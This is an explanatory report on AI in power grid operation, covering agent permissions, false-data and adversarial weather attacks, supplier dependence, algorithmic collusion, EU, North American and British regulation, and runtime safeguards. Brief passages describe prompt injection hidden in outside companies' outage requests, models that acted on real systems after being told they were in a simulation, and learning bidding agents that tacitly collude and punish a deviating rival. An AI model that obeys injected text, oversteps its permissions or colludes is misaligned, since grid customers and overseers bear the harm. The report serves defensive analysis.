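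An assistant can show data to the wrong employee even if the data stays on site. To prevent that, the retrieval system should check the user's access rights and only pass on text the user may see to the model. Companies also have to guard against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. Outage requests are an obvious route, since outside companies write them and can add free-form notes.

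### Reading, simulating and writing

The damage an AI product can do depends more on whether it can control grid equipment than on whether its developers call it an assistant or an agent. Some of CAISO's agents run automatically, either every night or when an event triggers them, but they produce only reports, answers and alerts. Their mistakes can affect the grid only if a person acts on them. An agent that can write settings or send instructions could change a protective relay's settings or a power plant's output before anyone has read its reasoning.

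The line between the two is easy to cross by accident. An orchestrator that writes and runs its own code can do anything its computer account permits, so making it read-only requires a read-only account. Confirmation prompts can also blur the line. In an alarm example from Kroposki's slides, the assistant asks for a yes or no before it restarts a data link, repeats a power flow calculation, and redispatches generation. The three prompts look alike, but repeating a calculation is harmless, while a redispatch changes the output of power plants. An operator who has just said yes twice may give the third prompt too little thought, and automation bias increases that risk. Prompts for actions that change equipment should look different and state exactly what will change.

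Simulators are meant to let an AI agent try out actions without affecting the real grid, but telling the agent that a grid is simulated doesn't ensure this. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models had acted on real outside systems after testers told them they were in a simulation. Digital twins carry this risk because they are useful only when they closely resemble the live system and receive its data. Engineers should make that data connection one-way, give the simulator separate passwords, and confirm before each test that a command sent from the agent's computer can't reach real equipment. Limits on the agent's permissions must hold even if it treats a live grid as an exercise.

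### Where official guidance places language models

CISA's guidance uses the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into levels. Sensors and switches are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, systems that supervise a process at level 2, site-wide supervision at level 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. According to the guidance, predictive machine learning typically belongs at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from operational technology.

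This describes typical use and is not a ban, and the guidance is not legally binding. It also allows for AI at level 3 that gives operators recommendations, without specifying the kind of model. CAISO's outage reviews fit the guidance easily, because staff do most of them before the day of operation and the tool works largely on documents. An alarm assistant is harder to fit because it needs live data from level 2. A company that follows the guidance would send a copy of the alarms up to the assistant and give it no way to send anything back to level 2.

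## False data, shared suppliers and many systems reacting at once

A forecasting model or controller can pass every test when tested alone and still fail in service. Its input data may be false, its supplier may have an outage that affects half the market, or thousands of similar systems may react to the same signal at once.

### False measurements

A state estimator detects a faulty sensor by comparing its reading with the others. Suppose 100 MW flows into a substation on one line and leaves on two others, at 60 and 40 MW. If the first meter shows 130 MW, the readings no longer add up and the estimator can flag the error. But if someone changes several readings so that they still add up, the estimator finds no error and produces a false picture of the grid.

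Liu, Reiter and Ning described this weakness in the founding study, *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, which later work such as *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (2015) cites. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (Mohammad, 2018) showed that an attacker who knew the network's layout could get false readings past the usual checks and distort prices at chosen points on the grid. Any AI that uses the estimator's results inherits the same errors.

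Equipment faults can do similar damage without an attacker. A remote terminal unit, which collects a substation's readings and sends them to the control room, may record a zero when its communications fail. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) points out that the estimator works around a missing reading but tries to fit a false zero. In its tests, doubling the share of outlying readings from 15% to 30% barely affected the data-driven estimators, but failed terminal units did more harm as grids got larger.

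Better estimators can limit the damage. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) reports a method that cut estimation error under targeted false data by more than 70% on simulated grids. The method could also flag and locate different types of bad data. Each update took less than a minute on a laptop for a grid of 2,383 buses. The remaining error could still matter on a line close to its limit.

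### False weather

Weather forecasts depend on a much longer chain of data, including readings from nearly a hundred satellites that different countries operate. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tested how far small changes to this data could mislead the AI weather model GenCast. They tried to produce false forecasts of extreme weather at 100 populated places, two days after the altered readings.

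Changing less than 0.1% of the measurements was enough to distort the forecast. At the highest level of tampering allowed, the forecast wind speed rose by 30.7 metres per second. Many turbines shut down in winds that strong, so a power forecast based on the false wind speed could show wind farms stopped when they would actually be running. A statistical test set to the exact noise level expected would have caught only about 3% of the wind cases.

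Imgrund and colleagues also removed real events from forecasts, including the European heatwave of 2006. An operator who relied on such a forecast could commit too few power plants. In this case a meteorologist would probably have noticed, because the altered forecast showed 5 to 10°C around the North Sea in summer, but subtler changes might look normal.

The tests assumed full access to the model, which is realistic for the many weather models that developers publish. They also altered the combined starting data directly, whereas a real attacker would have to falsify individual observations and keep up the deception as new forecasts came out. The tests therefore show a weakness in the model but provide little evidence of how likely an attack is. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that small changes to starting conditions could shift AI weather forecasts significantly.

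The models that turn weather forecasts into power forecasts can also be vulnerable. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) found that models predicting Germany's total wind output from weather maps were very susceptible to manipulated inputs, while models for single wind farms were fairly robust. The two kinds of model had different designs, so the size of the area may not explain the difference. Still, a system operator depends more on the national forecast than on the forecast for any one wind farm.

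### Checking the data

The best protection is a second source that shares as little as possible with the first. Two meters that report through the same terminal will both go silent if it fails. Imgrund and colleagues consider checking extreme AI weather forecasts against a physics-based model, but note that this would miss a storm missing from the AI forecast, because a calm forecast would not trigger the check. Operators would therefore need to compare the two forecasts every day. Even then, an error in a shared starting analysis could make both forecasts wrong. Live output from wind and solar farms is a more independent check, although it arrives late.

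Plausibility checks are easy to run and catch many accidental errors. Software can reject readings that show solar output at midnight, or flag a substation where every reading drops to exactly zero while its neighbours still show power flowing in. These checks do little against false data that someone has made consistent.

Data provenance means recording where each dataset came from and what has happened to it since. If a company discovers that a weather station has been sending false readings since March, it can use these records to find which forecasts relied on the readings and which models need retraining. Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) lists provenance records among the measures that supply contracts may cover. It also says that companies should secure data collection, for example with physical and technical protection at weather stations. CISA recommends training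 staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or even what they can see and hear.

### Depending on one supplier

N-1 security protects the grid against the loss of one component, such as a line or power plant, but planners can easily leave a shared software supplier off the list of components. Suppose ten companies each run 200 MW of batteries, and each loses its control software for one hour in every 1,000. If the failures are independent, three or more companies will be without software at the same time for only about one hour in 8 million. If all ten use the same cloud service and that service causes the failures, all 2,000 MW will be without software for almost nine hours a year. The batteries might keep following their last instructions, but nobody could redirect them in the usual way.

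The UK government gives a worse example, in which one cloud provider runs the optimisation software of both the system operator and the major generators. An outage could then disable the operator's tools at the same time as power plants stopped responding normally. Operators can also become dependent on outside services without noticing, through their equipment. CISA reports that some operational technology now comes with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work.

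CISA advises operators to secure several things from their suppliers:

- Disclosure of the AI features in a product, where the models came from and where they run, including a list of the software components.
- Notice if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- Conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control.
- Operation on site or without a continuous connection to the supplier's cloud, where the supplier can offer it.
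- A policy on how the supplier may use the operator's data, including whether it may train models on it and where it stores it.

Contracts should also require suppliers to give notice before updates. The UK government says a routine model update might subtly change how batteries are dispatched across a region. If a supplier updates every customer on the same night, any fault in the update will reach all of them at once. Advance notice gives operators time to test the update, and staggering updates limits how much of the grid a faulty one can affect.

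The right to switch AI off is of little use if the switch is on the supplier's website and the website is down. The product also needs another way to operate once the AI is off. Smaller network companies may struggle to get such terms from a large supplier, and a simpler product may then be the sensible choice. A contract may entitle a company to compensation after an outage, but compensation does not restore power. Ofgem is clear that a company cannot outsource its responsibility for safety or security.

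### Many devices, one signal

A tariff that gets cheaper at midnight could make many car chargers start at once, even though each is working correctly. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each did this, demand would jump by 700 MW. On a grid where losing a 1 GW power station makes frequency fall at about 0.2 Hz per second, this jump would make it fall at about 0.15 Hz per second.

A random delay of up to ten minutes for each charger would turn the jump into a rise of about 70 MW a minute, which reserves can follow much more easily. It would barely relieve the local transformer, because all the cars would still be charging by 12:10.

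Field evidence suggests that these local peaks occur in practice. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of cars that charge in response to prices. Six used field experiments or smart meter data, and five of those found a new peak. In four of the five, the peak appeared under time-of-use tariffs, which typically fix the cheap hours in advance.

Simulations have often produced much larger peaks, but Hirth argues that most of them exaggerate. In 34 of the 38 simulation studies, prices stayed the same no matter how many cars charged, whereas in a real market extra demand in the cheapest hour raises its price. Hirth's main model assumes that the wholesale price rises with the cube of national net load, with some adjustments. If electricity costs 50 per MWh in an hour with 30 GW of net load, it would cost 50 × (32/30)³, or about 61, in an hour with 32 GW. Once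 cars have added 2 GW to the cheaper hour, the two prices are equal and further cars have no reason to prefer that hour.

Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with a car that charged at the lowest cost. The results below show how the peak load on their shared local grid changed, after allowing for the growth in total consumption:

| | Prices held fixed | Prices react to charging |
|---|---|---|
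| Peak power drawn from the grid | +260% | +5% |
| Peak power fed into the grid, with cars able to discharge | +115% | −6% |

The 5% figure depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting how their customers' cars will respond, and Hirth says anecdotal evidence suggests they don't. It also assumes cars are spread evenly across the country. Charging on a street with far more electric cars than average can still overload the local transformer, because it hardly affects the national price. And since the model works in hourly steps, it can't show whether frequency would swing in the first seconds after the cars start charging.

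Controllers that respond directly to grid frequency could cause it to swing by overcorrecting. If a grid is 100 MW short and ten battery fleets each release 100 MW, the shortage becomes a surplus of 900 MW. If all ten fleets then reverse, frequency swings the other way. Conventional controllers avoid this by giving each unit a fixed share of the response. A learned controller trained alone might learn to make the whole correction itself, and testing a single copy would not reveal the problem. Developers should test many copies together, with realistic delays.

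Energy Systems Catapult, a British energy innovation centre, warns that algorithms with conflicting objectives could cause oscillations, and that an error in one could start a feedback loop and cause a large-scale failure. The warning is based on interviews and desk research, not measurements. The large electronic loads in Texas that cut their consumption after faults are a real example of quick reactions, but not evidence about AI.

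### Algorithms that keep prices high

Bidding software responds to competitors as well as to the grid. Economists call it tacit collusion when several sellers keep their prices high without agreeing to. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tested whether learning algorithms could come to collude this way on their own. Four simulated generators on a seven-bus grid learned to bid by trial and error, each aiming only to maximise its own profit.

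High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because a generator behind a congested line can charge more without any cooperation. The researchers therefore forced one generator to bid for its own short-term profit and watched the others. In two of the three cases they examined closely, competitors lowered their bids, which cut the deviating generator's profit, and later returned to their old bids, much as a cartel would punish a member that broke an agreement. When the researchers removed the algorithms' memory and made them focus on short-term profit, the punishment disappeared, but bids did not consistently fall. This suggests that limits on the grid also helped to keep prices up, and in the third case they appeared to be the main cause.

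Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose suspicious cases from 18 market setups, so their two-out-of-three result is not an estimate of how common collusion would be. Demand and costs never changed, which made it easier for the algorithms to settle into a pattern. During training, part of the software could also use joint market information, which real competitors should not share. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most experiments in this area use one algorithm, Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is widespread in practice. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used a different algorithm, but that doesn't make their simulated market more realistic.

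The strongest evidence from a live market concerns shared bidding software. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studied large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. Batteries with the same provider tended to raise and lower their bids together, even when competing companies owned them.

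Moving together could just mean that the software responds to the same shortages. To test for more, Eschenbaum estimated what each battery's stored energy was worth and recalculated the market result as if the battery had offered more of its power at a lower price. The test asks what value of λ best explains the bids if each battery maximises

own company's profit + λ × profit of other companies' batteries on the same software

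Suppose selling more power would earn a battery's owner 100 but cost the other companies 150 by lowering the price. The battery sells the extra power if λ = 0, but not if λ = 1, because the total effect is then 100 − 150 = −50.

During the evening peak, the estimate was close to 1, but only when one provider ran more than about 30% of the battery capacity near the market price. Below that share, the effect disappeared. It was strongest in bids submitted within 15 minutes of dispatch, when price forecasts are accurate, so poor forecasting probably doesn't explain it. Eschenbaum also compared the results with 500 artificial groups of batteries that used different providers, and none explained the bids as well.

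The estimated cost to consumers is $5.5 million a year, which is small for a national market but could grow with the battery fleet. The estimate is approximate because it holds all other bids fixed. The study also doesn't show that anyone designed the software to collude. Regulators should still be concerned, because if they checked only ownership, they would treat these batteries as independent competitors and find nothing wrong.

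Ofgem warns that companies could breach competition law by using AI to fix bids, prices or margins, exchange commercially sensitive information with competitors, or abuse a dominant position. Companies are responsible for the tools they buy as well as those they build, and IT directors and managers can be personally responsible for a breach. Penalties can reach 10% of global turnover, and courts can disqualify directors for up to 15 years. Ofgem says companies should keep an audit trail showing that they have checked their AI for compliance.

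Auditors can look for explicit instructions to coordinate, but algorithms that learn independently may not contain any. A battery owner also can't see how its software provider bids for competitors, but the owner can ask, as part of the contract, how many competing batteries the provider runs and whether the provider uses one client's data to set another's bids. Regulators could collect the same information across the market and add up capacity by software provider as well as by owner.

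### A grid that largely runs itself

In September 2026, the UK government described a future in which the energy system "largely runs itself", with AI agents representing every asset and coordinating continuously. Today an operator may order a wind farm to reduce output when a line is congested. Agents for generation, storage and demand would instead prevent the congestion. An autonomous system would run simulations over timescales from milliseconds to decades, while people set its goals and limits and supervised the results.

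The government calls this scenario deliberately stretching, and neither a prediction nor a preferred path. AI capable of such a transformation may arrive well after 2030, or sooner if current methods advance quickly. The government considers it plausible that, over the next two to five years, AI will spread through the energy system without changing who is accountable.

Several of the risks it identifies concern control. An operator may be formally responsible for a network but unable to examine decisions that depend on thousands of variables a second. Staff may lose the skills needed to step in. Private companies may adopt AI faster than network operators. A large aggregator, which controls many small devices as a group, could then shape the local market in ways the network company can't fully observe.

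Other risks come from the way systems interact. Hundreds of agents responding to the same signal could cause a local price anomaly that nobody can trace to a single decision, which makes it hard to assign blame or learn from the failure. An optimiser might also repeatedly favour areas with many smart meters because it can measure flexibility there, putting other communities at a disadvantage that nobody intended.

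Reliance on a few suppliers is the risk with the clearest parallel today, since two products already run most of the Australian battery capacity whose provider is known. The government suggests making it possible to switch suppliers, keeping simpler ways of operating available, and using smaller or local models where they are good enough. It asked the industry for evidence by 6 November 2026, including on how to check the safety of a whole system of interacting AIs, and plans to use the responses in its first AI for Clean Energy Strategy.

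## Which grid AI systems the law covers and who is accountable

The European Union has a binding AI law that covers some systems used in electricity supply. North America and Great Britain rely mostly on voluntary guidance and on older rules that apply to grid companies whatever software they use. Most of the AI now in control rooms falls outside the strict part of the EU law, so older rules matter a good deal there too.

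### The EU test for a safety component

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. Apart from outright bans, its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including AI meant to serve as a safety component in the management and operation of electricity supply. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the Act covers any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever it is based.

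The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the definition of a safety component. There are two ways to qualify:

- **Purpose:** the component's intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property.
- **Consequence:** its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its purpose.

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the law can also cover a system because of the consequences of its failure, even if the system seems to have nothing to do with safety.

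The amendment added two further paragraphs. One says that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation is not a safety component. The other says that a system is a safety component regardless if its failure would endanger health and safety. A dispatch optimiser whose only stated aim is to cut fuel costs looks exempt under the first rule, but it is covered by the second if its failure would overload a line and endanger health and safety.

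The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how the Commission would apply the test. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, they treat a system as high-risk only if the company deploying it is a "critical entity", meaning its government has designated it under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another. A designated company doesn't have to tell its suppliers about its status and can instead require compliance with the high-risk rules in its procurement documents.

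This condition makes sense for a small firm with one battery, but it works poorly for software that several companies share. If none of those companies is a critical entity, the software stays outside the class, even if its failure would affect all their batteries at once.

The guidelines still appear to be a draft, based on public sources in early December 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the final version should appear by the end of the year, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*. Some of the reasoning may change, because the Commission wrote the draft seven weeks before the date of the amended definition. The final version won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

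### Duties, dates and exemptions

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and sells it, or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a company that uses the system. A system operator that builds its own model and runs it in its control room is both.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, and design the system so that it keeps logs and people can oversee it. They must also have a quality management system and assess the system against the Act's requirements before it goes into use. In electricity, the provider does this assessment itself. According to the amending regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III use that can currently require an outside assessor.

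The deployer's duties are lighter. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, deployers must have trained people oversee the system, use suitable input data, keep logs for at least six months and notify affected workers. A breach can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A deployer can also become a provider by accident. Mills gives three ways: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a grid company buys a demand forecasting tool and later uses its output to decide when to cut customers off automatically, the company may take on all the provider's duties for a model it did not build. Under the 2026 amendment, the original supplier must then hand over documentation, describe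 known failure modes and give technical access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product is not to be turned into a high-risk system. Buyers should check contracts for this exclusion, since suppliers of forecasting tools have a strong reason to include it.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, including electricity supply, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The law presumes that a system built to these standards complies. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

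Systems already in service on 2 December 2027 stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier that lawfully sold one copy of a system before that date can also keep selling the same unchanged model without meeting the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were previously exempt, and a court may have to decide whether a state-owned system operator counts as a public authority.

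The exemption gives companies a reason to install AI before December 2027 and then avoid changing its design. This is a problem for grid models, which need regular updates as plants, batteries and large loads connect. Retraining the same design on last month's data is probably not a significant change, while switching to a new type of neural network probably is. Many possible updates fall between these two and are harder to classify.

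AI outside the high-risk class is still subject to other rules. All providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amendment no longer requires them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The European Commission (2024) has issued a network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows. The EU's binding 2017 guideline on transmission system operation requires operators to apply N-1 security whether a person, a solver or a neural network proposed the dispatch.

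### The Commission's electricity examples

A web summary of the draft guidelines, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, sorts typical grid systems into the two classes:

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone control guarding a site's perimeter | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Anomaly detection supporting decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | None stated beyond the critical functions |
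| Demand forecasting for grid optimisation | No | Core safety functions are handled separately |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances, supervised by a person | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Warnings of coming outages | No | One precaution among several, and it takes no action itself |
| Anomaly detection that a human operator checks | No | Only adds to the operator's information |
| Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks | No | Serves only cybersecurity and is separate from physical control |

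None of these examples covers AI that dispatches power plants, opens breakers or runs batteries, although such systems can do the most immediate damage. The nearest comparison is road traffic, where the Commission treats AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that only analyses traffic flow. By the same logic, a system like Swissgrid's autopilot, which activates balancing energy automatically, would probably be high-risk if an EU operator used it. TenneT's switching tool, which only advises, would probably be exempt. A few examples of active control in the final guidelines would be more useful than another forecasting case.

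### Do forecasts have no direct link to harm?

The Commission puts the imbalance forecasting system outside the class because the link to harm is not direct. This seems odd, since the Commission also accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and market participants, lead to poor dispatch, affect grid stability and eventually disrupt supply.

The word "direct" isn't in the amended definition or in the new paragraph on systems whose failure would endanger people. The idea comes from recital 55, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a court could take a broader view than the Commission.

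Several protections usually have to fail before a bad forecast causes anyone to lose power. Operators update their forecasts as the hour approaches, hold reserve for errors and can call on expensive plants at short notice. In June 2026, NESO's demand forecast was wrong by as much as 4.6 GW, and NESO says the system ran reliably. The two inquiries into that month may complicate that account, but large forecast errors clearly don't routinely lead to blackouts.

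It is hard to argue that core safety functions are separate from a forecasting model when they depend on its forecast. Suppose solar output falls 2,000 MW short of the forecast on a foggy morning and the operator can get 500 MW from neighbouring grids. If the operator always holds 1,500 MW of reserve, nobody loses power. But if the model also sets the reserve, and set it at only 700 MW because it gave clear skies a high probability, the operator has to disconnect 2,000 − 700 − 500 = 800 MW of customers. The forecast error is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has also reduced the reserve that protects against that error.

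An AI dispatcher can also act on a forecast without a person checking it first, so a bad forecast could lead to wrong instructions to power plants before anyone notices. The consequence route might then make the forecast high-risk along with the dispatcher, even though the same forecast shown on a control room screen would probably be exempt.

### The case for a narrow class

The amending regulation says the old definition was too unclear and risked making systems high-risk when the danger did not justify it. The duties on high-risk systems cost money, and they apply to AI but not to conventional software with fixed formulas. If every AI forecast were high-risk, a company that replaced an old statistical formula with a better neural network would take on documentation, assessment and logging duties that the formula never had, so some companies would keep the formula. Open Climate Fix's solar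 forecasts were about 40% better than those they were compared with, so discouraging companies from using such tools could itself make the grid less safe.

More documentation would also do little to reduce the largest forecast errors. Even perfectly documented training data could lack examples of extreme conditions, such as a British June when the temperature reaches 37.7°C.

According to the Florence School, stakeholders and researchers often make the opposite complaint, that the definition is too narrow. One worry is demand-side management software, which shifts customers' electricity use to suit the grid. Its only stated purpose may be to cut costs, yet it may shift hundreds of megawatts of demand at once.

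A narrow class seems right for ordinary forecasts that people review and separate reserves back up, but it is poorly justified for forecasts that set those reserves or trigger actions automatically. The law could already cover the latter through its consequence route, and the Commission would only need to add examples that distinguish forecasts by how operators use them.

### Telling the anomaly detectors apart

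The examples on anomaly detection are harder to defend, because a control room engineer might reasonably think they describe the same product. In both, AI detects anomalies in data patterns during grid operation. The high-risk example does this to support decisions about critical functions, while an exempt example does it so that an operator can check the anomalies.

Human involvement can't distinguish the high-risk system from the exempt one, because the high-risk system also only supports decisions. The amended definition doesn't mention human involvement either. The "critical functions" don't help much, because the Commission exempts a tool that warns of a coming outage, even though such a tool surely concerns grid stability.

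The Commission also exempts outage warnings because the grid can operate safely without them. Elsewhere in the same list, it treats a similar fact as a reason to label a system high-risk. AI that spots overweight vehicles on weak bridges is high-risk even though the bridge can be managed without it, and the Commission compares it to an emergency button. Recital 55 likewise describes safety components as things the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function.

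A missed outage warning is more dangerous than a false one, because people who rely on an alarm may stop looking for problems themselves. A false warning doesn't cause an outage, but a false fire alarm doesn't cause a fire either, and the Act lists fire alarm control in data centres as an example of a safety component. McCann FitzGerald's summary of the draft also lists detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm as a safety function.

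Analysing past anomalies to improve how engineers run the grid next year is easy to recognise as an exempt use, because a mistake doesn't need immediate correction. For live tools, the most workable reading is to ask whether another safeguard would catch the same problem in time if the AI missed it. Suppose a tool meant to detect growing swings in the power flowing between two regions fails to raise an alert. The operator loses a few minutes' notice if the old threshold alarms are still on, but if the company has switched them off because they sounded too often, nobody may notice the swings until lines start to trip.

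This reading fits the Commission's description of exempt tools as one safety measure among several. But it makes a tool's legal class depend on how each control room is set up. The supplier may not know the setup, and the class could change even if the software stays the same. Until the final guidelines clarify this, a cautious operator would treat live anomaly detection for critical functions as high-risk, especially after retiring an older alarm.

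### North America: binding standards and optional advice

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, these become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, under powers Congress granted in 2005. Penalties can exceed $1 million per violation per day. NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, but it is advisory, and companies cannot be fined for ignoring it.

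The standards bind operators whatever tool they use. TOP-001, for example, requires transmission operators to act to keep their area reliable and to ensure that the state of the grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes. PER-003 requires certified people in the main control room jobs. If a learned model does the assessment and misses an overloaded line, the operator has the same duty to keep the grid secure as it would with conventional software.

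This approach avoids the EU's arguments about classification, because the operator is responsible for the result whether or not a forecast counts as a safety component. The drawback is that the duties fall on the companies that own and run the grid, while a software supplier that sells the same faulty model to 20 of them normally answers only to its customers. NERC's standards also cover only the high-voltage grid, so oversight of AI that manages batteries and car chargers on local networks falls mostly to state regulators.

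CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology is also advisory, unlike NERC's cybersecurity standards, which are mandatory. Its partner agencies include the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, so it reaches grid companies in Europe as well as North America. After an incident, a regulator or court could still use the guidance to judge what a careful operator would have done.

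### Great Britain: existing licences

Ofgem published the first edition of its AI guidance in May 2025 and the second on 13 May 2026. The guidance sets out good practice and has no legal force of its own. Based on its current understanding, Ofgem considers the existing regulatory framework appropriate for governing AI, but says it may change its approach as the technology develops. Energy companies must already meet their licence conditions and comply with laws on data protection, equality, and health and safety.

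Ofgem doesn't ask companies to set up separate governance for AI, but their existing arrangements have to take account of its unusual features. One is that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", as Ofgem puts it. This is slightly at odds with the view that existing rules are enough. Rules based on results work well when failures are frequent and small, because the regulator can see and respond to them, but less well for a controller that performs perfectly for three years and then fails in a storm, when the first bad result may be a blackout. The EU's requirement for evidence in advance has an advantage in such cases, at least for the few systems it covers.

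Industry objected to prescriptive wording in the guidance. The objection has some merit even though the guidance is non-binding. After an outage, Ofgem would very likely compare what the company did with what the guidance recommended, and could start to treat recommendations as requirements. But softer wording can leave companies unsure what is expected of them. A small network company told only that its controls should be proportionate has little idea how much testing will satisfy the regulator.

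Ofgem offers some help with that problem through its AI Reg Lab, where companies can discuss how the rules apply to new or uncertain uses of AI. The lab has run every four months since October 2025. Ofgem has also proposed a sandbox for testing AI before live use. In May, it planned to issue a call for input in summer 2026 on AI assurance, meaning ways to show that a system is trustworthy.

The government was still preparing its AI for Clean Energy Strategy in autumn 2026, and the call for evidence closed on 6 November. The strategy could lead to new licence conditions or legislation, though it would not itself change any licence. New rules might be needed for the largely self-running grid that the government has described. Ofgem says its guidance is based on current AI and doesn't try to anticipate changes on that scale.

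### Who answers for an outage

Suppose a grid company uses a supplier's AI to choose a dispatch. After a software update the model ignores an N-1 limit, an engineer approves the result, a line trips and 200,000 customers lose power. In all three places, the grid company has to answer to its regulator first. The supplier's position varies more:

| | Grid company | Software supplier |
|---|---|---|
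| European Union | Answers to its energy regulator, and to the AI authority if it broke its duties as a deployer | Answers to the AI authority if the system is high-risk, otherwise mainly to its customer |
| United States | Answers to NERC and the federal regulator, and often to a state regulator | Answers mainly to its customer under the contract |
| Great Britain | Answers to Ofgem under its licence | Answers mainly to its customer under the contract |

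The Florence School points out that the AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong but contains no liability rules. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive but later withdrew it. The EU instead extended its Product Liability Directive to software, so people harmed by a defective AI product can claim from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. That directive doesn't cover damage to the electricity network. If a faulty dispatch destroys a transformer, the grid company has to rely on its contract and on national law, which varies by member state.

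In the United States, state law largely decides whether customers can recover their losses. The Supreme Court of Texas, for example, ruled in 2023 that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, which shields it from most claims for damages. A regulator can still hold ERCOT to account, but a business that lost a week's production would probably recover nothing from ERCOT.

In Britain, Ofgem ordered NESO to analyse the events of June 2026, which showed that the grid company has to explain what happened. A grid company therefore needs contracts that let it get the answers its regulator will expect from its suppliers. Inside the company, Ofgem wants clear lines of accountability over the whole life of an AI system, with named roles for owning and reducing each risk, and independent challenge to decisions about those risks. Without these, the engineer who approved the dispatch could easily be blamed, even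 though they may have had only two minutes to decide and no way to see that the update had removed a limit.

Finding out what happened may be harder than deciding who is responsible. One expert told Wilden that most utilities can't reconstruct what an AI system read and did. If so, a company may be unable to show that the supplier's update caused the failure, and would then bear the cost itself. Outages with many causes are harder still. If 50 companies' battery controllers all respond to one price signal and overload a line, each company may have complied with its contract, its licence and the AI Act. The system operator would still have to answer for the overload, although it didn't choose the controllers and had no right to inspect them.

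## Limits on AI actions and fallback when it fails

Some protections work before anyone in the control room notices a problem. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that design, testing and mathematical verification each leave gaps, and recommends adding protection that works while the system runs.

### From input checks to fallback

The first safeguard is to check the AI's inputs. Software can reject readings that are too old to use or physically impossible, such as a battery charge of 130%. It can also switch to another method when current conditions fall outside the range of the training data. These checks usually test each input separately, so they can miss an unusual combination. For example, a cold, sunny public holiday may pass because the training data includes cold days, sunny days and public holidays, even if it includes no day that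 was all three.

Permissions limit which equipment the AI can reach. A battery controller needs to set the battery's output, but it does not need to open breakers, change relay settings or edit its own limits. The device that receives the commands should enforce these permissions, because a rule inside the AI can fail along with the AI. The one-way data connections that CISA prefers suit advisory tools, but an AI that controls equipment needs a path for sending commands. Engineers can restrict that path to a few types of command.

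The next protection is a limit on the size and speed of each change. If an AI mistakenly orders a 500 MW change and the limit is 50 MW a minute, the full change takes ten minutes, and reserves can respond in the meantime. When one system runs many devices, the limit must also cover their total, since 200 batteries that each change by a harmless 5 MW add up to 1,000 MW. Strict limits also slow down helpful responses.

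Software can simulate each proposed action on a model of the grid before sending it. The switching program in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) runs only when a line is loaded above 90%. A neural network ranks the possible actions, and a simulator tries them in that order. The program takes the first action that brings every line below 90%, or does nothing if no action would.

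Protective relays still work if every other safeguard fails, provided they have their own sensors and the AI can't change their settings. But they are crude, and disconnecting an overloaded line can overload neighbouring lines, so the other limits should stop the AI well before a relay has to act.

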